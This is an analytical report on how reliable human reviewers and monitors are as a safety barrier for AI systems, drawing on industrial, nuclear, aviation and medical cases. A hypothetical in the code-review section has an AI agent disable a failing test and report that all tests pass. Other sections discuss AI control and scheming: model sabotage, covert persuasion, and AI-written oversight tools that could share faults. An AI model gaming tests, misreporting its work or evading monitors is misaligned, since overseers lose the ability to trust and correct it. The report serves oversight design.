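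HSE's guidance on control systems calls for safety-related alarms to be independent of the process control system, with a verified operator workload and a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant". People who review AI systems rarely have such a well-defined task, because organisations mostly use people for the cases that need judgement. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment had no alarm or rehearsed response, and they let through 86% of the dangerous commands.

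### When a reactor regulator accepts manual action

Nuclear plants often have several copies of a digital control system so that one can take over if another breaks. This doesn't protect against a design defect, because every copy has it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore asks applicants to analyse what would happen if all the copies failed together.

The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), now in its ninth revision, tells the commission's staff how to judge those analyses. It notes that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such failures are, but that plants can still prepare for their effects. One acceptable protection is for operators to do by hand what the automatic system would have done, or something else that has the same result. They must be able to do it in time, and the action has to meet four criteria:

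1. A human factors evaluation has shown that the action is feasible and reliable.
2. The equipment that supports the action is unlikely to share the automatic system's failure.
3. Operators can reach that equipment during the event, it works in those conditions, and its quality is adequate.
4. The displays and controls have the functions needed to keep the plant within its operating limits.

The second criterion is the most useful for an assessor of human oversight. It covers both the displays operators use to detect a problem and the controls they use to respond. The NRC advises connecting manual controls downstream of any equipment that the failure could affect. If a pump's start button sends its signal through the failed computer, pressing it does nothing, so the button has to connect between the computer and the pump.

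A message telling an AI agent to stop is likewise an upstream control, because it works only if the agent reads it and complies. Cancelling the agent's password at the database is a downstream control, which works whatever the agent does.

The NRC normally expects the main control room to have independent displays and controls for the most important safety functions, such as shutting down the nuclear reaction and cooling the core. Operators must also have approved procedures and training. An applicant can propose another approach if the plant's design is equally safe.

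These criteria are more specific about equipment than about the operator's thinking. An operator with fully separate instruments can still misunderstand the event the same way the software's designers did. The human factors evaluation has to cover that possibility, and the 737 MAX shows how an evaluation can miss it.

### What Boeing assumed about its pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when its angle to the airflow became too steep. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A wrong reading from one of the two sensors that measured this angle was enough to trigger MCAS. Pilots could counter the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

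After two crashes killed 346 people, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed this hazard. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that:

- pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement
- they could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength
- they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column
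- they would follow a procedure they had memorised for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves it

The NTSB's report gives no deadline more specific than "immediate" action. Partly because of these assumptions, Boeing classified unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That classification determined how strict the system's safety requirements were.

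Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. But the tests did not simulate the faulty sensor, which in real flights also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

Three crews faced this combination, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The first flew a Lion Air 737 MAX on the flight before its crash. The captain switched the stabiliser motor off, then back on, and off again when the problem returned. The crew then trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

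On the next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In response, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expanded the runaway stabiliser procedure and told pilots to leave the motor off for the rest of the flight.

Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cutout switches, and flight data indicate they used them. By then the stabiliser was holding the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The data suggest the motor was on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS moved the stabiliser once more, and the aircraft crashed. The switches were downstream of MCAS and could stop it from moving the stabiliser, but they could not reverse the movements it had already made.

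The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told reporters that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed" (quoted in AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB*, 2019). The NTSB based its conclusions on preliminary accident reports and acknowledged that design, training and pilots' earlier experience could also affect how crews respond.

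Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and the company used them for all its models. As early as 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found no method for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and then require manufacturers to use those methods.

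This was a common-cause failure of the system and its human backup. One bad sensor made MCAS act, gave the captain false readings and set off alerts that competed for the crew's attention. An assessor who asked only whether a trained pilot could stop a runaway stabiliser would have found good evidence in Boeing's simulator that one could. The assessor also needed to ask what else the pilot would see and hear when MCAS went wrong.

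### The same tests for an AI reviewer

Most of these criteria carry over to someone who reviews an AI system, though some fit better than others.

| Criterion | For an AI reviewer | Where the analogy is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the initiating event | The reviewer did not write the instruction or set the permission that led to the error | Many AI errors have no clear initiating event |
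| A signal that does not share the failure | The reviewer sees records that the system did not write and cannot change | There is often no alarm, only an output that looks normal |
| Controls downstream of the failure | The reviewer can block the action or cut off access without the system's cooperation | An agent may have several routes to the same result |
| Capable | The reviewer has the expertise and written grounds for rejection | The possible errors are not a fixed list |
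| Fast enough | Noticing, deciding and stopping take at most half the time before harm | An agent can do harm in seconds |
| Tested | The reviewer catches planted errors in normal work | A planted error may be easier to spot than a real one |
| Audited | Someone checks the evidence on a schedule and after each model update | Models change far more often than plants |

The lack of a fixed list of AI errors is a serious problem. A LOPA analyst can name the deviations that matter, such as high pressure or low flow, and write a response to each, but an AI model can go wrong in ways that nobody has described. LOPA gives operators no credit for diagnosing new kinds of fault, so if it were applied strictly, most general review of AI outputs would get no credit.

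Reviewers are useful because they sometimes notice things that nobody planned for, but that doesn't provide a failure rate. A safety argument can include credit for the reviewer catching specified errors, such as commands that delete data, and treat anything else the reviewer catches as a bonus.

The NRC has another way to deal with unknown errors. It accepts that most digital control systems are too complex to test fully and that engineers cannot know all the ways they could fail, so it considers what operators could do if the system failed, whatever the cause. An assessor could likewise suppose that an AI agent has started to act harmfully for an unknown reason, then check whether the reviewer would find out from a source outside the agent and could still stop the agent.

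Relying on a separate alarm to alert the reviewer works better for actions than for advice. A deleted database is obvious whatever caused the deletion, but a wrong diagnosis may never trigger an alarm. Without one, the reviewer is more like an operator on an inspection round, who finds a problem only by looking in the right place. A reviewer who checks a random 5% of outputs will miss at least 95% of the errors on average, however carefully they read.

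The protection that the customary 0.1 provides also depends on how often errors occur. HSE uses the probability of failure on demand for safety systems that have to act no more than about once a year, and failures per hour for systems that act more often. The operator at the overfilling tank faces one demand in ten years. An AI agent that takes 1,000 actions a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong produces one demand a day, so a reviewer who fails one time in ten lets an error through about every ten days.

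### The oversight in Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on an analogy with human employees. The company reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their employers. It tested the model for comparable stealth and situational awareness, and concluded that the model did not have enough of either.

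This approach avoids the harder task of proving that the model has no harmful goals, and it gives outsiders something definite to check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* praises the safety case's clear structure, its thoughtful evaluations and the decision to publish them for others to use.

Google DeepMind also listed objections to its own argument. An AI might act too fast for people to oversee, or have more opportunities to do harm than an employee. It might be so good at programming that people could not follow its work. Reviewers might face more AI-written code than they could check, and economic pressure might weaken oversight. The company considered these objections important but expected its argument to hold for the near future.

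The external team could not tell whether the case had supported a decision to deploy the model or was research. It applied the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than Google DeepMind intended. Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its capability thresholds for misalignment as exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for accepting that risk.

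In an appendix, the team sets out a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case has not established its conclusion. It does not try to show that severe harm will happen. It argues on five grounds that the reliance on human oversight was unjustified:

- Google DeepMind did not define the reviewers' roles, who can approve actions, how quickly anyone can intervene, how concerns are escalated or how to shut the model down.
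- Severe harm has occurred despite ordinary oversight, as in the CrowdStrike outage, the losses at Knight Capital and a case at the bank Société Générale.
- AI systems differ from employees. They work faster and in greater volume, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once.
- Oversight in practice is likely to be weaker than the case assumes, because checking costs money and people come to trust a system that usually works.
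- People fail as overseers in predictable ways, through automation bias, too many alerts, time pressure and manipulation by the model.

The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because the failures at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital were accidents, whereas Google DeepMind's reasoning concerned deliberate, covert harm. Knight Capital's loss was also below Google DeepMind's $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. But the premise in the case's diagram, "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", is not limited to deliberate acts, and the CrowdStrike outage contradicts it.

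Google DeepMind's own tests provide stronger evidence. In one, current models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. The team considers this poor evidence about stealth, because persuasiveness, weak oversight or time pressure on the users could also explain it. But all of those explanations are also a problem for anyone relying on human oversight.

The counter-case also raises a common-cause problem. If AI systems help write the code, monitoring tools and logs that people later use to oversee AI, a fault or sabotage in that work could disable the oversight. In the NRC's terms, the displays and controls might then share the failure they are supposed to reveal.

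The published case supplies only one of the five parts of a claim, the error, which it describes as three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. It does not give a signal, an action, a deadline or a failure rate for the people involved. The team's own model of the deployed system indicates what was missing by distinguishing the person who sets the AI's task, the person who examines its outputs or alerts, and the person who can block actions, revoke access or take the system offline.

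The employee analogy might still be right, but nobody can test it because the safety case does not describe the oversight. The team suggests that Google DeepMind limit its claim to a specific environment with specific oversight mechanisms. The safety case would not apply where those mechanisms are absent.

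## Checking what evidence the reviewer sees

A reviewer can catch an error only if something they see looks different when the system is wrong. Gaube and colleagues say that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and how well the available interventions work. A skilled reviewer with full power to refuse can still fail if the error is undetectable. Suppose an AI system tells a clerk that a supplier has confirmed its new bank details. If the clerk has no other information, the message looks the same whether or not it is true.

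The nuclear regulator deals with this problem in reactors by requiring that operators' displays be unlikely to share a failure with the automatic system. Someone assessing an AI reviewer usually has to work through the problem fact by fact.

### Tracing each fact to its source

An auditor first lists the facts that could change the reviewer's decision, then traces each one through every copy and summary to the person or instrument that first observed it. The auditor notes the date of that observation and who could have altered the record since, then marks every fact that reaches the reviewer only through the system.

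One of Gaube and colleagues' examples is an AI tool that highlights suspect regions of a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding. For a radiologist using such a tool, the trace might look like this:

| What the radiologist uses | Where it comes from | Only through the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the waiting scans | The tool ranks them by urgency | Yes |
| Probability of a bleed | The tool calculates it from the scan | Yes |
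| Highlighted region | The tool draws it on the scan | Yes, but the radiologist can look at the region |
| The scan itself | The scanner | No, but the tool depends on it too |
| The patient's symptoms | A doctor's examination | No |

The scan needs a separate mark because the tool and the radiologist both rely on it. A blurred region can mislead both, even though the tool did not alter the image.

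Reviewers typically get several kinds of information only through the system they are checking. Its summary may leave out an important detail. If it also selects which cases the reviewer sees, the reviewer can't find errors in the rest. Its confidence score usually comes from the same input as its answer, so a forgery good enough to fool the system may also get a high score. Its explanation may sound plausible even when its answer is wrong, and its account of what it did may include steps it never took.

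A reviewer who sees only the system's summary and explanation can check whether the two are consistent, but not whether they are true. If both contain the same mistake, the reviewer will miss it. The assessor should therefore assume a conditional miss rate close to 100% for such errors, however good the reviewer is.

Coherence is much better evidence when the facts come from separate sources. If a tank's level gauge shows a steady level while separate meters show more liquid flowing in than out, at least one instrument is wrong or the tank is leaking. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) develops guidance for judging whether control-room displays help staff detect and manage such faults. One misreading by an AI system can shape its summary, score and explanation, so these are not separate sources.

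### One code change seen in three ways

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to speed up the customer search in software that several client companies share. The agent stores recent results for reuse, but labels each one with only the search words, not the client's name. When two clients search for "Smith", the second may see the first one's customers. An existing test catches this, so the agent disables the test. It then reports, "Added caching to customer search. All tests pass."

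The description is literally true, because the failing test no longer runs. A reviewer who reads only the description has no reason to refuse.

A reviewer who reads the full change can see the disabled test and ask why it was disabled. They might also spot the missing client name, but only if they know that clients must not see each other's results. Another reviewer gets the results of the original tests, which are run on a separate server from a copy the agent cannot edit. That reviewer sees a failure without having to understand the code.

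Each view reveals different errors:

| Error | Agent's description | Full change | Separately run test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did a different task and says so | Yes | Yes | Only if a test covers the request |
| It disabled a test without mentioning it | No | Yes | Yes, if the original test fails |
| It claims to have run tests that it never ran | No | No | Yes, if the code fails them |
| It mixes up clients' results | No | If the reader spots the cause | Yes, if a test searches as two clients |
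| It added a line that sends data to an outsider | No | Yes, if the reader notices the line | Rarely |
| The programmer asked for the wrong thing | No | No | No |

The test result is the best evidence of a fault that someone thought to test for. It provides little evidence of unwanted additions, such as the line that sends data out, so the reviewer still needs to see the full change. Neither shows whether the request itself was mistaken, so the reviewer also has to ask the people who use the search.

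These views are separate from the agent's account only to the extent that they reach the reviewer without passing through the agent. A test result that the agent pastes into its message is part of that account. The reviewer should get the result directly from the test server and the full change from the code repository. Even then, tests that the agent wrote may reflect any misunderstanding it has of the task.

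The value of each view depends on how much more often it looks reassuring when the change is sound than when it is harmful:

odds of harm after seeing it = odds of harm before × P(reassuring, given harmful) / P(reassuring, given sound)

Suppose 2% of the agent's changes are harmful. If its descriptions read well for 98% of harmful changes and 99% of sound ones, a change with a good description still has a 1.98% chance of being harmful. If 20% of harmful changes and 99% of sound ones pass the separate tests, a change that passes has about a 0.4% chance of being harmful. A longer description would hardly help, since a mistake that affected the first paragraph will probably affect the rest.

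People can be effective at this stage. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, a maintainer's refusal stopped the agent's unsanctioned code.

### When explanations help people reject wrong answers

Experiments give limited support to the idea that explanations correct misplaced trust. Developers often offer them for this purpose, on the theory that a reviewer who sees bad reasons will reject the answer.

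In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Some cases came with predictions from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was 80 or older. Seeing those predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

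Some of the clinicians saw heat maps of the areas of the chest X-ray that had supposedly driven the prediction. For the biased model, these areas were irrelevant to the diagnosis, so the maps should have revealed the bias. These clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between them and the clinicians who saw no maps could have been due to chance. The clinicians also had the X-rays, symptoms and test results, so part of the problem was that they deferred to the model's answer despite good evidence against it.

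Written explanations can increase trust in wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. People relied more on the model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or the explanation was inconsistent. Inconsistencies can therefore help readers who notice them, but an explanation can be consistent and still be wrong.

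In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2023) had eighty online workers judge whether claims were true. Those who read a model's explanation were about as accurate overall as those who read passages from Wikipedia, and were faster. But when the explanation was wrong, its readers were right only about 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Showing arguments for both sides raised that to about 56%, but lowered accuracy when the single explanation had been right.

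*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports a clearer benefit, based on five studies with 731 participants. People solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, highlighting the AI's route made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, because following a marked route is much easier than solving the maze. Highlighting made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve almost as quickly as they could follow the route.

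Fok and Weld (2023) make the general argument in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a person do better than the AI alone only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They think few explanations do this, because many tasks have nothing a person can check as easily as tracing a route. This fits the results above fairly well, since the heat maps showed which parts of the image influenced the model but did not let a clinician verify whether the patient had pneumonia.

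An assessor can ask what the reviewer could check after reading the explanation, and how long the check would take. For a clerk reviewing an invoice, "The invoice matches purchase order 4417" is useful if the clerk can open the order in the company's own records, while "The invoice is consistent with past purchases" doesn't identify which records to open. References to specific records help only if reviewers check them, so the assessor should also find out how often they do.

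The same caution applies when a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence for overseers, although other methods cannot yet fully replace it.

### Petrov's evidence from outside the warning system

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", according to Aksenov's *Stanislav Petrov: The man who may have saved the world* (BBC, 2013).

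Petrov reported a malfunction partly because he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, as he told Hoffman (1999) for the Washington Post's *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut*. He also distrusted the system, which was new. Aksenov adds that radar operators told Petrov they had registered no missiles, though under the rules he was supposed to base his decision on the computer's readings.

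Tracing Petrov's evidence would have shown that the five reported launches and the reliability rating both came from the satellite system. That system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches, and its high confidence did not protect against the error. Petrov's knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start came from elsewhere, so the reflections could not affect it. If he had followed the rules and considered only the computer's readings, he would have had much less reason to doubt them.

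This is one case, known largely from Petrov's own recollections, and he later said he was only about 50% confident. His main argument would also have failed if the first strike had been small. But his evidence had different weaknesses from the satellite's, as a second barrier's evidence should. An assessor can make sure that outside evidence is available and that the rules allow reviewers to use it, and shouldn't rely on them to improvise as Petrov did.

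### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles struck a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian deaths in war, has identified by name at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children. Sources quoted in Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, said the US military's initial reviews indicated within a week that the United States was responsible.

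The error probably came from an old record. The school stood on the same block as Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy buildings, on land that had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) found that the school was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. US officials cited in a July letter from Senator Tim Kaine to the defence secretary said the target data still classed the building as military. Kaine (2026) also cites public reporting that an analyst questioned this classification as early as 2019, yet the military kept revalidating the school as a target.

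Evidence from outside the target data was easy to find. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published an analysis of satellite images showing separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth by 2017. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes what anyone could have found with a web search.

AI may have contributed. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir disputes that its software was at fault and says there is no evidence that it was. Public reporting has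 not established what part, if any, Maven played in selecting the school. If the military was already revalidating the target in 2019, the error was in the data long before this campaign.

The people and the machine may still have relied on the same outdated source. Maven gives users a single synchronised view of the battlefield, and people validate the AI's labels in the same interface, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The shared view helps people coordinate, but it can also spread a wrong entry to everyone at once. If Maven ranked the building using the old record and officers then confirmed it against that record, their approval added no protection against this error, and more approvals made the same way wouldn't have added any either.

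But the reported warnings complicate this explanation. Cohen's sources say military databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua, names two databases with notices that updates were needed before use. It adds that analysts were under pressure to supply targets and updated mobile ones first, such as missile launchers and aircraft. The report relays CNN's reporting, so it doesn't independently confirm the account.

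If that account is right, the commanders had a signal and overrode it. A fresh satellite image would have corrected the stale record, but someone also needed the time and authority to hold the strike until it was checked. An assessor who finds only one of these problems could fix it and leave the other in place.

A target "revalidated" last month may rest on a photograph taken ten years ago, so its record should show the dates of both the review and the original observation. A new review should not reset the age of the evidence unless someone has looked at the place again.

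The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by November 26, according to Newsweek. Cohen reports that an outside general submitted an investigation in April, and that the military command responsible for the strike had kept it since. An American official told CNN that the delay was due to further examination of failures that went back years and involved several layers. Until the findings are released, outsiders cannot tell which sources each approving officer saw, or whether the warnings reached all of them.

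## Checking whether the system's answer sways the reviewer

A reviewer with good evidence may still go along with the system, a tendency called automation bias. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, for example, hospital clinicians deferred to a biased model.

Published estimates of the share of automated errors people let through range from under 10% to about 80%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between people and tasks, and some comes from how researchers count. Many studies also lack unaided judgements of the same cases, so they can't separate the system's influence from mistakes people would have made anyway.

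### Wrong outputs and missing warnings

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong output, as when a radiologist reports a bleed because the AI tool highlighted a harmless shadow. An error of omission is a failure to notice a problem that the system didn't flag, such as a real bleed that the radiologist misses because the tool highlighted nothing.

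Both terms come from aviation research. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes early experiments in which students monitored simulated aircraft systems with a computer aid that sometimes gave wrong advice. The experiments suggested that people commit errors of omission because they become less vigilant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, aviation and monitoring studies have found both kinds of error, and the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

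A reviewer who must approve each output is mainly at risk of errors of commission, because the system's answer is always on the screen. A monitor who waits for alerts is mainly at risk of errors of omission. Errors of omission can be harder to avoid because a missing alert, unlike a wrong output, gives the person nothing to check. A safety argument that relies on a monitor therefore needs evidence about errors the system fails to flag. Testing whether the monitor rejects false alarms doesn't provide that evidence.

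### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

Alberdi and colleagues found errors of omission among professionals who read mammograms for breast screening. The readers used R2 ImageChecker, a marking program of the kind that Strigini and colleagues modelled. An earlier clinical trial had found that the program made no difference on average, but the trial included only about 16 cancers that the program had missed. For their own study, Alberdi and colleagues chose 60 patients, 30 with cancer, including 20 whose cancers the program had failed on. Twenty readers examined the X-rays with the program's marks, and 19 others later examined them without the marks.

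| Cancers | Number | Recalled by readers with the program | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all | 9 | 21% | 46% |

These figures help separate the difficulty of the cases from the program's influence on readers, which Strigini and colleagues' sequential model could not do. Readers without the program missed 10% of the cancers it had marked correctly and 43% of the 20 it had failed on. They never saw its marks, so the difference must arise because some cancers are hard for both people and software to detect. Readers with the program missed 61% of those 20, and the extra 18 percentage points are a rough estimate of how much the program's failures swayed them.

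The estimate is rough because Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random. They recruited the second group only after the first had done surprisingly badly. Readers with the program recalled fewer patients in every category, including those without cancer, so they may have been less willing to recall patients in general. A general reluctance would not easily explain why the gap was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and only 9 for correctly marked ones. Even excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on the X-rays, readers with the program recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for the other group.

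The readers had also learned in the earlier trial that the program rarely missed a cancer, and nobody told them that this set was different. Ten of the twenty filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four of those ten thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a missing mark could lead a reader to search the image less thoroughly, or to dismiss something suspicious because the program had not marked it. An eye-tracking study supports the first explanation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists looked less often and for less time when an AI had missed the cancer. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%.

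Treating a missing mark as reassurance can be reasonable. R2 ImageChecker placed about two marks on the average case, so an X-ray with none was more likely than usual to be normal. A reader who checks unmarked X-rays less carefully may perform well across a year's cases but still be a poor barrier for the few patients whose cancer the program missed.

### Readers helped and readers hindered

The earlier trial's average hid opposite effects. In that trial, 50 readers each examined 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with the program and once without. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. They scored each reader by the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy patients recalled, and rated each cancer's difficulty by how many readers missed it without the program.

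The program helped the 44 lower-scoring readers slightly, raising their sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six best readers, sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points when they used the program. Unaided, those six had recalled about 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for the rest, so the drop was larger than their original lead.

The program marked only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers, so it was least useful on the cases where readers most needed help. An assessor who picked the best unaided readers as a backup would have picked the group that the program hindered most.

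The result for the best readers is less certain than it may appear. It is based on six people and 15 cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 25.7 points, and Povyakalo and colleagues set the group boundaries after seeing the pattern. People selected for an unusually good first performance also tend to do worse the next time, with or without a computer. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt this explains the drop, because a reader's score was only weakly related to sensitivity.

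There is also some evidence from ordinary practice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites work by Fenton and colleagues that found screening was less accurate across a whole population with computer-aided detection. The chance of ranking a random patient with cancer as more suspicious than one without cancer was 87.1% with the aid and 91.9% without it. This result measures overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how often readers missed the cancers that the software had missed.

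### How far experience protects

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest effects in mammography. In the study, 27 radiologists gave each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

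| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the study compared right suggestions with wrong ones and included no unaided readings, so the drop in accuracy combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. A tool that was wrong 30% of the time would also be unusual in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, praises the study's design but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the AI.

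Experts resisted false alarms much better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when working alone but only 23% with the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, so a modest effect on the experts could have gone unnoticed. A false alarm also identifies a spot that an expert can inspect and dismiss, whereas a suggested category gives them less to check.

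The effect was also fairly small among specialists in another field. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy on average. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate about 7% of the time, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier studies in other medical fields. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

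Rosbach and colleagues' 7% and Dratsch and colleagues' 80% for inexperienced radiologists measure different things. The 7% counts only correct judgements that wrong advice reversed, while the 80% counts every error made alongside a wrong suggestion, including those the radiologist would have made anyway. The relevant figure for a safety argument is the conditional miss rate, which includes both kinds of error.

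### What the West Point figures count

The choice of denominator strongly affects how army cadets compare with the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

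Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages appear to cover all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, and the results are adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These rates count people who switched to the wrong answer but not those who had it from the start, so they aren't conditional miss rates either.

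The cadets clearly did better, but the reason is unclear. They receive training in AI and in military decisions. They also answered 77% correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer. The cadets still did better after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people's experience of AI changed a lot in between.

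Neither group was significantly more likely to change an answer for an AI than for a human analyst. But the cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained. Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration, since people should give more weight to a well-tested system. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it would have made cadets more likely to follow bad advice as well as good.

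The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This count probably includes trials where the person's first answer already agreed with the advice, so they had nothing to change. Otherwise, both groups would have turned down most of the correct advice they received.

### How hard the error is to check

How many errors people catch depends heavily on what they have to do to find them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked them whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves and made some wrong in known ways.

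Workers caught 82% of figures with errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. The same workers caught only 31% of figures that appeared in the right cell but broke one of the task's rules, such as the requirement to cover the whole company. An assessor who tested them only with swapped digits would greatly overestimate how many errors they catch.

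Nobody in the experiment worked without a suggested figure, so it can't show how much of the 69% was automation bias and how much was failure to understand the rules. Some of its other results do bear on bias. Workers who had to correct each figure they rejected let more errors stand, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics. A small bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference, and neither did whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong.

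People may not correct an error even when it is easy to check. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Each of the five answers was already labelled correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw a version with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw a version with only one, which deserved a 2. Half the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and half that an AI had.

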